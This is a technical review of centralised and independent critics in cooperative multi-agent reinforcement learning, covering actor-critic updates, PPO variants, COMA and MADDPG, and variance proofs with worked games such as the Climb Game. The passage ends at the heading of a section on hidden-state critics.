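# Centralised critics and independent learners in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: when global information helps and when it causes overfitting

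## Actors, critics and what each agent can see

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. The agents may be robots, vehicles, network routers or units in a computer game. In one large family of methods, each agent has an actor, or policy, which is usually a neural network that turns the agent's observations into an action. Training also needs a critic, which learns to estimate future reward. The training algorithm makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was worse.

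An actor can use only what its own agent observes, because it will have nothing else once training is over. The critic can use more, because researchers usually train teams in a simulator, where they have access to every agent's observations and to facts about the environment that no agent observes. A centralised critic takes in some of this global information. A local critic gets only its own agent's observations, and an agent that trains with one is an independent learner, which treats its teammates as part of the environment. Giving the critic more information has sometimes hurt learning, and many researchers have tried to work out when and why.

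Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, trained a speaker and a listener to cooperate in a two-dimensional world with three landmarks of different colours, one of which is the target. The speaker observes the target's colour and can broadcast a symbol at each step. The listener hears the symbol and observes the landmarks' positions and colours, but not which one is the target. The team earns more reward the closer the listener gets to the target.

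Early in training, a critic that receives only the listener's observations can learn only the average value of a move across different targets. The symbols mean nothing yet, so moving towards the red landmark gains reward when red is the target and loses reward otherwise, and nothing in the critic's input separates these cases. Adding the speaker's observation lets the critic value each case correctly. However, the listener still cannot tell the cases apart, so its actor has to settle on one way of moving for all of them until the symbols acquire a meaning. The extra input therefore makes the critic more accurate but does not obviously improve the listener's training. The speaker has a related difficulty, because if it sends the right symbol and the listener moves away from the target, training makes the right symbol less likely.

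### The team problem as a model

The standard formal model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines it as a set of $n$ agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, a transition function $T$, an observation function $O$, one reward function $R$, a horizon (the number of steps) and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

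At each step, the environment is in a state $s$, which no agent observes directly. The agents act simultaneously, each agent $i$ choosing an action $a_i$, and these actions form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The team receives a single reward $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$. Each agent then receives its own observation $o_i$, with the joint observation drawn according to $O$.

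A single observation may give an agent little information, so the agent does better to remember its history $h_i$, the sequence of its own actions and observations so far, in order, starting with its first action. The joint history $\mathbf{h}$ contains every agent's history. An actor is a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, the probability of each action given that agent's history, and the team's joint policy is the product of the actors' policies. The aim is to find the set of actors that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$.

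Some papers use "state" to mean the combined observations of all agents, whereas Amato uses it only for the true underlying state. The distinction matters a good deal for critics. Many papers also define policies that depend only on the latest observation. Such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, though they do well when the latest observation contains nearly everything relevant.

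The problem is hard because each agent must act on its own history. For an ordinary decision process with one fully informed agent, the time needed to compute an optimal policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP, the same task is NEXP-complete, which in the worst case means roughly doubly exponential growth. Practical methods therefore give up on optimality and improve the actors in small steps.

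### How a critic trains an actor

Take a single agent first. The critic $\hat V(h)$ estimates the total reward still to come from history $h$. The agent takes action $a_t$, receives reward $r_t$ and arrives at a longer history $h_{t+1}$. The algorithm computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t)$$

and then adjusts the actor's parameters $\psi$ and the critic's parameters $\theta$, with step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

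$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\,\gamma^t\,\delta_t\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\delta_t\,\nabla \hat V(h_t).$$

The term $r_t + \gamma \hat V(h_{t+1})$ is the estimate after one more step of experience, and $\hat V(h_t)$ is the estimate before it. If the critic predicted 4 points before the step, the step earned 1, the critic now predicts 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then $\delta_t = 1 + 4.5 - 4 = 1.5$, so the action went better than predicted. The term $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction in which the actor's parameters must move to make that action more likely, so they move that way by an amount proportional to 1.5. If $\delta_t$ is negative, they move the opposite way. This $\delta_t$ is an estimate of the advantage, $A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h)$, where $Q(h,a)$ is the expected future reward after taking $a$ at $h$ and $V(h)$ is the expected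 future reward at $h$, averaged over the actor's choices.

The critic enters $\delta_t$ twice, and its two appearances carry different risks. The subtracted term $\hat V(h_t)$ is a baseline. It cannot bias the update, however wrong it is, because it does not depend on the action: averaged over the actor's choices, its contribution is

$$\hat V(h)\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid h) = \hat V(h)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) = \hat V(h)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

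A good baseline only reduces the variance of the policy gradient, which is how much the update fluctuates from one sample to the next. But the term $\gamma \hat V(h_{t+1})$ depends on the agent's action, so an error in it can push the actor in the wrong direction.

With several agents, each actor keeps its own $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, and the designer chooses the number that multiplies it:

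$$\delta_i = r + \gamma \hat V_i(h_i') - \hat V_i(h_i) \quad \text{or} \quad \delta = r + \gamma \hat V(\mathbf{h}') - \hat V(\mathbf{h}).$$

The first multiplier comes from a local critic, and the second from a centralised critic that receives the joint history. Both use the team's reward $r$, and the disagreement over critics is only about which multiplier to use.

### What a critic can receive

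Critics fall into four groups by their input. For the listener's critic in the task above, the inputs would be these:

| Critic input | Estimate | Content for the listener's critic |
|---|---|---|
| Own history | $\hat V_i(h_i)$ | Landmark positions and colours, and the symbols heard so far |
| All histories | $\hat V(\mathbf{h})$ | The same, plus the target colour that the speaker observes |
| Hidden state | $\hat V(s)$ | The true positions and the target colour at this moment, with no record of earlier symbols |
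| Histories plus state | $\hat V(\mathbf{h}, s)$ | All of the above |

In this task the two agents between them observe almost the whole state, so the last row adds little to the second. In other tasks it adds a lot. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) had small groups of units fight in the strategy game StarCraft and limited each unit's field of view to its weapons' firing range. Their global state covered every unit on the map, including enemies that nobody on the team could observe. But a history can also contain information that the hidden state lacks, because the hidden state describes the environment at one instant and omits what each agent has had the chance to find out.

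A critic may also take actions as input and estimate $Q$ instead of $V$. Lowe and colleagues' MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one critic per agent, $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, on the actions of all agents and on $\mathbf{x}$, which contains at least all their observations and optionally more of the state. Some systems combine rows of the table. In the StarCraft experiments, the critic received the global state and the current observation of the agent being evaluated, as in the first and third rows, but without the memory.

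The critic can use information that will be unavailable in deployment because the engineer discards the critic after training and keeps only the actors. Methods that choose actions directly from a value function do not have this freedom, since that function must run on whatever the agent observes. Researchers call training with extra information and then acting without it centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). Amato traces CTDE to work on planning for Dec-POMDPs and, before that, to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s, and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has defined it formally. He counts a method as CTDE if it uses any information or coordination during learning that is absent during execution. CTDE requires a separate training phase, so agents that must learn during deployment, with no simulator and no link to one another, cannot have a centralised critic.

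### PPO, IPPO and MAPPO

Most recent comparisons of critics use one algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It addresses a weakness of the plain actor update: a large step based on a small sample can wreck a policy. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho = \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)$ between an action's probability now and its probability when the agent collected the data, and it maximises

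$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the advantage is +2 and the old probability was 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.6 lifts the objective from 2 to 2.4. Raising it further gains nothing, so the incentive stops there. For an advantage of −2 the incentive to make the action rarer stops at a probability of 0.4. The minimum matters when the policy has drifted the wrong way: if the probability of that bad action has risen to 0.75, the unclipped value of −3 applies in full, and so does the pressure to come back. Clipping limits the size of the step. The sign of $A$, and with it the direction, still comes from the critic.

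Independent PPO, or IPPO, gives PPO a local critic. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) computed each agent's advantage using a critic that takes the agent's own recent observations as input. The advantage is a sum of the prediction errors at successive steps, with shrinking weights, $A_t^i = \sum_l (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}^i$, where $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. They clipped each agent's policy separately and used the team reward in place of an individual one. Multi-agent PPO, or MAPPO, is the same algorithm with a centralised critic. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two only by the critic's input. The two algorithms are therefore identical when each agent's observation describes the full state,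 as in the football scenarios they tested.

The name "MAPPO" is used more loosely than "IPPO". Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a critic that receives the full state or, if that is unavailable, all agents' observations concatenated. Yu and colleagues concatenated the observations in their particle-world tasks, but on StarCraft they combined global information with features specific to each agent. Amato's textbook version uses the joint history. A critic that receives the same input for every agent gives them all the same advantage, while one with agent-specific input can give them different advantages, so a "MAPPO" result is hard to interpret without knowing which critic was used.

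IPPO is also usually less independent than its name suggests. In the usual implementations, all agents share one actor network and one critic network, both trained on everyone's data. The agents still behave differently, because they observe different things and often receive an identifying number as input. But agents that pool their experience this way are not learning independently in the everyday sense, and Amato classes IPPO with shared weights as a CTDE method. Even with separate networks, the standard algorithms have all agents update at the same time on data from the same episodes, which might not be possible for robots learning separately in the field. Comparisons of IPPO and MAPPO therefore mostly test the effect of what the critic receives, and are much weaker evidence about whether to centralise training in general.

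### The case for centralised critics

MADDPG and the StarCraft method of Foerster and colleagues, called COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), appeared within weeks of each other in 2017 and made centralised critics popular. Lowe and colleagues gave a theoretical reason and a practical one. The theoretical reason concerns non-stationarity, the change in an agent's apparent environment as its teammates learn. If the critic knows every agent's action, the environment's response no longer depends on the policies behind those actions:

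$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N).$$

A critic with this input should need less relearning each time a teammate changes.

The practical reason for using a centralised critic was coordination. On the speaker and listener task, four older algorithms without one all failed, as the listener learned to ignore the speaker and moved to the middle of the landmarks. With MADDPG, the listener reached the target 84.0% of the time. Lowe and colleagues hypothesised that the other methods lacked a consistent gradient signal. Yu and colleagues later ran IPPO, which uses local critics, on the same task with separate networks for the speaker and the listener, and it ended only slightly below MAPPO. This makes the 2017 failures weaker evidence against local critics in general, since they were partly due to the algorithms as well as to the critics' inputs.

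Lowe and colleagues also gave a theorem about noise. $N$ agents each choose between two actions by tossing a coin, the team scores only if all choices match, and the chance that a one-sample gradient points the right way shrinks in proportion to $0.5^N$. The example does not quite work as printed, because with two equally good ways of matching, the true gradient at the starting point is zero. It does work if only one particular joint choice scores, but even then it is no argument for centralised critics. In a one-step game, a perfect critic of the joint action returns the reward, so an actor that weights its sampled update by that critic makes the same noisy update as one that uses the reward directly. MADDPG's actors learn differently, by following the slope of the critic with respect to their own action.

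COMA added the problem of credit. When the whole team gets one reward, an agent cannot easily tell what its own action contributed, and the noise grows with the number of teammates who are exploring. COMA's critic $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ supplies a comparison for each agent:

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\big).$$

The second term holds the teammates' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ fixed and averages over the actions agent $i$ could have taken. Subtracting it leaves the difference that agent $i$'s choice made.

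Foerster and colleagues tested the effect of a centralised critic separately from that of the counterfactual term, which few later studies have done. On four StarCraft maps, a centralised critic without the counterfactual term won 83%, 67%, 65% and 36% of games, while the better of two local critics on each map won 56%, 63%, 57% and 27%. The 95% confidence intervals are clearly separate only on the first map. Adding the counterfactual term raised the win rates to 87%, 81%, 82% and 47%, a larger gain on every map but the first than the centralised critic alone had brought. The local and centralised critics also differed in architecture as well as input, since the local critics shared most of their layers with the actor and the centralised critic was a separate network.

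Other researchers accepted this conclusion more readily than they repeated the test behind it. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) collected the benefits that papers since 2017 had attributed to centralised critics: faster or more stable training, lower variance, greater robustness and more cooperative behaviour. It reported that nobody had proved these claims or tested them properly, because papers rarely compared a new method with a version of it that used local critics. This criticism is slightly unfair to COMA, which did make such a comparison, but fair to most later work.

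Researchers were still making the case for centralised critics in 2024. In *Improving the Efficiency and Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Deekshith and colleagues taught trains to share a simulated railway. They credited global critics with more consistent value predictions and with eliminating non-stationarity, but abandoned theirs because the computation it needed grew with the square of the number of trains and information about distant trains destabilised learning. In the same year, Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, called CTDE the most common approach and wrote that it can often perform well. His text of September 2026 is more guarded. He writes there that a centralised critic gives steadier value estimates when teammates change their policies but makes the actors' updates noisier, and that choosing between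 critics is a trade-off that is not straightforward in practice.

The claims that a centralised critic makes learning steadier and helps agents coordinate both need testing. Researchers can prove how each critic affects the actors' updates on average, but the proofs usually assume that the critic has already learned its values perfectly, which no critic in training has. In small tasks, such as those Tan used in 1993 to test whether agents gain from sharing what they sense, researchers can calculate the right answer and see when training fails to find it, though a pattern from a two-agent game may not hold in a large one. Benchmarks and applied comparisons cover larger problems, but the systems they rank seldom differ only in the critic. Experiments that change only the critic's input come closest to isolating a cause. Studies of growing teams, some using graph networks that pass a critic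 only its neighbours' features, can show whether an answer found with five agents still holds with fifty.

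## Proofs about critics that see every agent's observations and actions

The strongest mathematical results about critics apply to critics that have finished learning. Lyu and colleagues (2021) held every actor fixed and assumed that each critic had been trained until its estimates were exact. They compared the updates that a local critic and a centralised critic, which receives every agent's history and action, would then give the same actor, and proved that the two updates are equal on average and that the centralised critic's update has at least as much variance. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) gave cleaner proofs of both results under fewer conditions in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

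### The same update on average

Both critics in these proofs estimate action values: the joint value $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$ for the histories and actions of the whole team, and the local value $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ for agent $i$'s own history and action. Many joint situations are compatible with what agent $i$ knows. The local value is the average of the joint values over all of them, each weighted by its probability under the team's current policies:

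$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\,\big].$$

The equation holds because both sides average the team's future reward. The right-hand side does this in two stages, first within each joint situation and then across situations.

An actor's update multiplies a value by the direction $\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$, which depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action. To find the average update from a centralised critic, one can therefore average over the teammates first and leave the direction alone:

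$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla\log\pi_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\mid h_i,a_i\big]\,\nabla\log\pi_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i\big].$$

The last expression is the average update from a local critic. The argument works for any number of agents and any reward.

Both methods average over what the teammates may have seen and done. With a local critic, this happens while the critic learns its values, whereas with a centralised critic it happens in the actor, whose updates use joint values that vary from sample to sample. Lyu and colleagues concluded that, in theory, centralising the critic cannot be expected to produce a better policy. This goes slightly further than the proof, which shows that the updates are equal on average at any given set of policies. Two learners whose updates have different amounts of noise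 can still end up with different policies.

In their 2021 proof, Lyu and colleagues cut every history to a fixed length, so that each possible history has a stable long-run frequency, and argued that one-step learning drives each critic to a unique set of values. But when an agent forgets its oldest observation, its next history no longer contains its previous one, and a critic that learns from its own next estimate can settle on values that differ from the true averages. The 2024 proof avoids this problem by using full histories.

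### The Climb Game

The Climb Game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, has two agents who each choose one of three actions, once. They share the reward in this table:

| | Agent 1 plays $u_1$ | Agent 1 plays $u_2$ | Agent 1 plays $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays $u_1$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 plays $u_2$ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 plays $u_3$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose both agents begin by choosing at random. Agent 1's local values are the averages of the columns:

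$$Q_1(u_1)=\tfrac{11-30+0}{3}=-\tfrac{19}{3},\quad Q_1(u_2)=\tfrac{-30+7+0}{3}=-\tfrac{23}{3},\quad Q_1(u_3)=\tfrac{0+6+5}{3}=\tfrac{11}{3}.$$

Agent 2's are the row averages, −19/3, −17/3 and 5/3. Both actors therefore move towards $u_3$ and away from $u_1$, although the best outcome requires both to play $u_1$.

A centralised critic learns the whole table, including the reward of 11, but this does not help agent 1's actor. When agent 1 tries $u_1$, its partner plays each of its three actions a third of the time, so the values 11, −30 and 0 used in the actor's updates again average −19/3. With either critic, both agents abandon the joint action with reward 11.

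Researchers call this trap a shadowed equilibrium, in which a good action looks bad because it earns a high reward only if the teammate also switches. In the Climb Game, if agent 2 splits its remaining probability evenly between $u_2$ and $u_3$, then $u_1$ is agent 1's best action only when agent 2 already plays $u_1$ more than 65% of the time. Separate actors could play $(u_1,u_1)$ without communicating, but they fail to find it because every small step towards it loses reward.

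Lyu and colleagues reported that both methods converged in training to $(u_3,u_3)$, which gives a reward of 5. This pair is not an equilibrium. If agent 1 plays $u_3$, agent 2 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to $u_2$, and agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by switching to $u_2$ as well. Neither agent can improve on $(u_2,u_2)$ alone, so that pair is the shadowed equilibrium. Lyu and colleagues also cite a result that exact updates from these critics end at an equilibrium, so training seems to have stalled at $(u_3,u_3)$. A plausible reason is that $(u_1,u_2)$ gives a reward of $-30$. When agent 1 hardly ever plays $u_2$, agent 2 therefore prefers $u_2$ to $u_3$ only once agent 1's probability of playing $u_1$ is below 1 in 31. By then agent 2 may have nearly stopped trying $u_2$, and an actor learns slowly about actions it seldom takes. The equality between the two critics holds whichever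 of these outcomes the runs reached.

### Why the centralised critic's update is noisier

Write $v$ for $\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$ and $v_k$ for its component along one parameter of the actor. The two updates have the same mean, so their variances differ by the difference between their mean squares:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Q\,v_k]-\mathrm{Var}[Q_i\,v_k]=\mathbb{E}\big[v_k^2\,(Q^2-Q_i^2)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[v_k^2\;\mathrm{Var}(Q\mid h_i,a_i)\big]\ \ge 0.$$

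The second step works because $Q_i$ is the mean of $Q$ for a given $h_i$ and $a_i$, and the mean of a square minus the square of the mean is a variance, which cannot be negative. The centralised update is therefore at least as noisy as the decentralised one in every parameter. They are equally noisy only when, for each $h_i$ and $a_i$, $Q$ stays the same whatever the teammates have seen and done.

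In 2021 Lyu and colleagues made a stronger claim, that every entry of the covariance matrix is at least as large with a centralised critic. Their argument relied on the matrix $vv^\top$ having no negative entries, but if $v=(1,-1)$, its off-diagonal entries are −1. The 2024 proof covers only the diagonal entries, which are the variances of the separate parameters and are enough to support the conclusion about noise.

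The extra noise has two sources, which Lyu and colleagues call multi-action variance and multi-observation variance. With $-i$ standing for all agents except $i$, the standard rule for splitting a variance separates them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q\mid h_i,a_i)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}_{-i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}(Q)\big]}_{\text{teammates' actions}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathbf{h}_{-i}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}[Q]\big)}_{\text{teammates' observations}}.$$

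The action term measures how much the value changes with the teammates' random choices when their histories are fixed, so it shrinks to zero as their policies become deterministic. The observation term measures how much the value changes with what the teammates have seen, and it can remain even when every actor's policy is deterministic.

The Morning Game of Lyu and colleagues contains only action noise. Agent 1 chooses pickles or cereal, and agent 2 chooses vodka or milk. Cereal with milk gives a reward of 3, pickles with vodka gives 1, and the other two combinations give 0. If agent 2 chooses at random, the local value of cereal is always 1.5. The joint value of cereal is 3 with milk and 0 with vodka, so it has the same mean but a variance of 2.25. The local value of pickles is 0.5, and the joint value is 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25. Both critics move agent 1 towards cereal on average,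 but the centralised critic's updates vary with agent 2's drink.

The Guess Game adds noise from observations. Each of two agents sees a random bit and chooses a bit, trying to match what the other saw. The team earns 10 if both match, −10 if neither does and 0 otherwise. Under random play, the local value is 0 for every observation and action. The joint value is 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $\tfrac14\cdot100+\tfrac14\cdot100=50$. This variance has two equal sources, because each guess adds or subtracts 5 points. Once agent 1's observation and action are fixed, the outcome of its guess depends on what agent 2 saw, and the outcome of agent 2's guess depends on agent 2's action. Each contributes a variance of 25.

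Lyu and colleagues write that the local value in this game is 0 for any policies, which is true only on average. If agent 2 always chooses 1, then agent 1 can expect 5 points when it has seen a 1 and −5 when it has seen a 0. Its own action still makes no difference to the expected reward, so its actor has nothing to learn, and every update from a centralised critic is noise. Agents that cannot share observations cannot earn 10 every time, whereas separate actors in the Climb Game could have earned the full 11. Lyu and colleagues also ran the Guess Game with a third action, which always pays 5 if both agents choose it. Agents with local critics learned to choose it more reliably than agents with centralised critics, though larger batches reduced the difference.

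### Limits on the extra noise

The derivation above gives the sign of the difference, and the size depends on the task. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved an upper limit for teams in which every agent observes the full state, so that only the teammates' actions contribute. For $n$ agents, the variance of agent $i$'s centralised update minus that of its local update is at most

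$$\frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2}\sum_{j\ne i}\epsilon_j^2\ \le\ (n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Here $B_i$ is the largest norm of $\nabla\log\pi_i$, $\epsilon_j$ is the most that agent $j$'s choice of action can raise or lower the team's value relative to its average choice, and $\epsilon$ is the largest $\epsilon_j$ in the team. In the proof, the agents reveal their actions one at a time, and the joint advantage is the sum of the changes in value at each step. From this, Kuba and colleagues showed that the variance of the joint advantage is at most the sum of the variances that the individual agents cause.

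This is only an upper bound, so its growth with $n$ does not show that the noise grows too. That depends on the reward. If the reward is a sum of independent contributions from each agent, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the joint value given agent $i$'s action is exactly $(n-1)\sigma^2$, which grows linearly with $n$. If the teammates' actions do not affect the reward, there is no extra noise at any team size. Dividing the summed reward by $n$ does not help, since it shrinks each agent's own signal along with the noise.

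*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) treats the bound as an approximate equality. In a team of $N$ agents, the variance of an agent's update approximately equals the noise from its own exploration plus $(N-1)$ times the noise from each other agent. The paper's experiments confirmed that the variance grows linearly with team size in a congestion game. If this holds, the batch has to grow in proportion to the team to keep the error constant. However, the formula describes updates that use sampled returns, which independent learners often use too, so it is better evidence that updates are noisy in large teams than that centralised critics cause the noise.

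A baseline can remove part of the noise. With COMA's counterfactual baseline, Kuba and colleagues proved, the excess over a local critic is at most $(\epsilon_i B_i)^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, which no longer contains the number of agents. The Morning Game is small enough to show what each choice of multiplier does. Suppose agent 1's actor has one adjustable preference per food and turns the preferences into probabilities with the usual softmax formula. At even odds, each sample changes the preference for cereal by half the multiplier if agent 1 took cereal, and by minus half if it took pickles. The average value of the game is 1, and the four outcomes are equally likely:

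| Multiplier | Cereal, milk | Cereal, vodka | Pickles, milk | Pickles, vodka | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local value | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Joint value | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Local value minus 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Joint value minus 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Joint value minus COMA's baseline | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

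Every row has the same mean, as the equality theorem requires. Subtracting the average value lowers the noise by the same amount for both critics, so the gap between them stays at 0.3125. COMA's baseline lowers the noise further, but its update still depends on whether agent 2 took milk. No baseline of this kind can remove that dependence, because Kuba and colleagues showed that a baseline affects only the variance due to the agent's own action, not the variance due to the state or the teammates' actions. They compared COMA with a local critic that has no baseline, and in the Morning Game the two tie at 0.25. A local critic with its own baseline has no noise.

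Kuba and colleagues also derived the baseline that minimises the variance. COMA's baseline averages the values of the agent's actions, weighted by their probabilities. The optimal baseline multiplies each weight by the squared length of $\nabla\log\pi_i$, so that rare actions, which cause large updates, count for more. In their numerical example, an agent has three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 2, 1 and 100. The variance is 1,015 with COMA's baseline and 673 with the optimal one. Adding a version of the optimal baseline to multi-agent PPO raised the win rate on one StarCraft map from zero to 90%. The comparison used critics that estimate action values, because the method cannot work with the usual PPO advantage, which uses only a critic of $V$.

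Another way to lower the noise is to leave irrelevant agents out of the critic. In *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Syed and Bai (2025) study teams in which each agent has its own reward and the engineer knows which agents affect which others. In a building with a temperature controller in each room, for example, heat passes only between rooms that share a wall. For each agent, they identify every agent whose state or action can influence that agent's future rewards, and prove that its action value depends only on this group. A critic restricted to the group is therefore exact, and they prove that its update has a lower total variance than a fully centralised critic's. The gain depends on the group being small, but influence spreads from neighbour to neighbour over time, so over a long horizon the group may grow to include most of the team.

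### Exact critics, fresh data and action values

The proofs by Lyu and colleagues assume that the critics are exact, the data come from the current policies, and the critics estimate $Q$. Training rarely meets these conditions.

Assuming exact critics favours the local critic in particular, because it skips the work of averaging over teammates' actions. In the Morning Game, a centralised critic can learn all four values by seeing each combination of actions once. A local critic must estimate cereal's value of 1.5 from rewards of 3 and 0. After cereal has been chosen four times, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.75, which is large compared with the true difference of 1 between cereal and pickles.

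If the local critic averaged the rewards in the current batch, its update would be as noisy as the centralised critic's. Replacing each reward in the samples where agent 1 chose cereal with the average reward of those samples leaves the sum unchanged, so the actor's total update is the same with either critic. The local critic's update can therefore be steadier only because it draws on earlier batches, when the teammates may have behaved differently. So Lyu and colleagues expect local critics to have more bias and less variance in practice, and they do not expect either critic to be better in general.

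The condition on the data matters for a similar reason. Suppose agent 2 used to choose milk 10% of the time and now chooses it half the time. A local critic trained on the old data values cereal at 0.3 and pickles at 0.9, so it pushes agent 1 towards pickles, which is now the worse choice. The centralised critic's four values are still correct, because the payoff of each combination has not changed. But these correct values help only if the algorithm samples agent 2's action from its current policy. If it reuses the recorded actions, the average update is as outdated as the local critic's. PPO violates the condition on the data mildly, because it reuses each batch several times while all the actors change. Methods that store old experience for reuse, such as MADDPG, can violate it badly.

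The assumption about action values matters most for comparisons of IPPO and MAPPO. Both algorithms build an advantage from sampled rewards and a critic of $V$, and neither multiplies its update by an estimate of $Q$. In the Morning Game the agents have seen nothing before they act, so both critics learn the value 1 and both algorithms multiply by the reward minus 1, which gives a variance of 0.3125 (the fourth row of the table). IPPO's local critic does not average out agent 2's choice of drink, because that choice enters through the reward. The theorem about noise therefore does not establish that MAPPO's updates are noisier than IPPO's.

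McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, analysed advantages of this kind. In their setting, the learning algorithm controls some members of a team, and the others follow fixed policies that it does not know. One critic receives the histories of the controlled agents and the other receives everyone's. If the critics are unbiased, both kinds of advantage are correct on average. If both also use the same sampled return and differ only in the baseline, the critic with everyone's histories gives the less noisy advantage for a given action whenever

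$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_V}{2\sigma_Q}.$$

Here $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_V$ are the standard deviations of the action's value and of the baseline across the possible histories of the uncontrolled teammates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the value and the baseline. To see why a correlation helps, suppose an agent's partner is skilled or clumsy with equal probability, and the agent cannot tell which. Action A earns 10 with a skilled partner and 4 with a clumsy one, action B earns 8 and 2, and the agent picks between them at random. A local critic has a baseline of 6, so the advantage of A is +4 or −2 depending on the partner. A critic that knows the partner has a baseline of 9 or 3, so the advantage of A is +1 in both cases and no longer varies with the partner's skill.

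The condition can fail for a particular action. Suppose a safe action always returns 5, while a risky one returns 20 with a skilled partner and −10 with a clumsy one. If both partners are equally likely and the actor picks each action half the time, the local baseline is 5 and the safe action's advantage is always 0. The better-informed baseline is 12.5 with the skilled partner and −2.5 with the clumsy one, so the safe action's advantage becomes −7.5 or +7.5. Its variance rises from 0 to 56.25, but the risky action's variance falls by more, from 225 to 56.25. In general, the reduction in variance averaged over the actor's own choices equals the variance of the better-informed baseline, which cannot be negative. This does not quite guarantee lower variance in the actor's update, because rare actions carry extra weight there.

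These results are consistent with those of Lyu and colleagues. An exact local critic of $Q$ would value A at 7, and subtracting 6 would also give +1 every time, but PPO has no such critic. The analysis also applies to an ordinary learning team at any one moment, if we treat one agent as controlled and its teammates as uncontrolled, with their policies frozen. In McAlinden and colleagues' experiments, the critic with everyone's histories matched or beat the more restricted one.

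A centralised critic can reduce the variance of policy gradients if the algorithm averages the critic's values over the teammates' policies. In the Morning Game, averaging the joint values of cereal over agent 2's policy gives 1.5, the same as an exact local critic, and removes the noise. The estimator that Lyu and colleagues analysed does not get this benefit because it uses the action each teammate happened to take. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the opposite of the 2021 theorem as a general principle, crediting centralised critics with lower variance because they can take expectations over actions that the player does not control, but this reasoning applies only to algorithms that take those expectations. The computation for full averaging also grows quickly. With nine teammates and five actions each, every update requires evaluating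 nearly two million combinations.

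## Proofs about critics that see the hidden state

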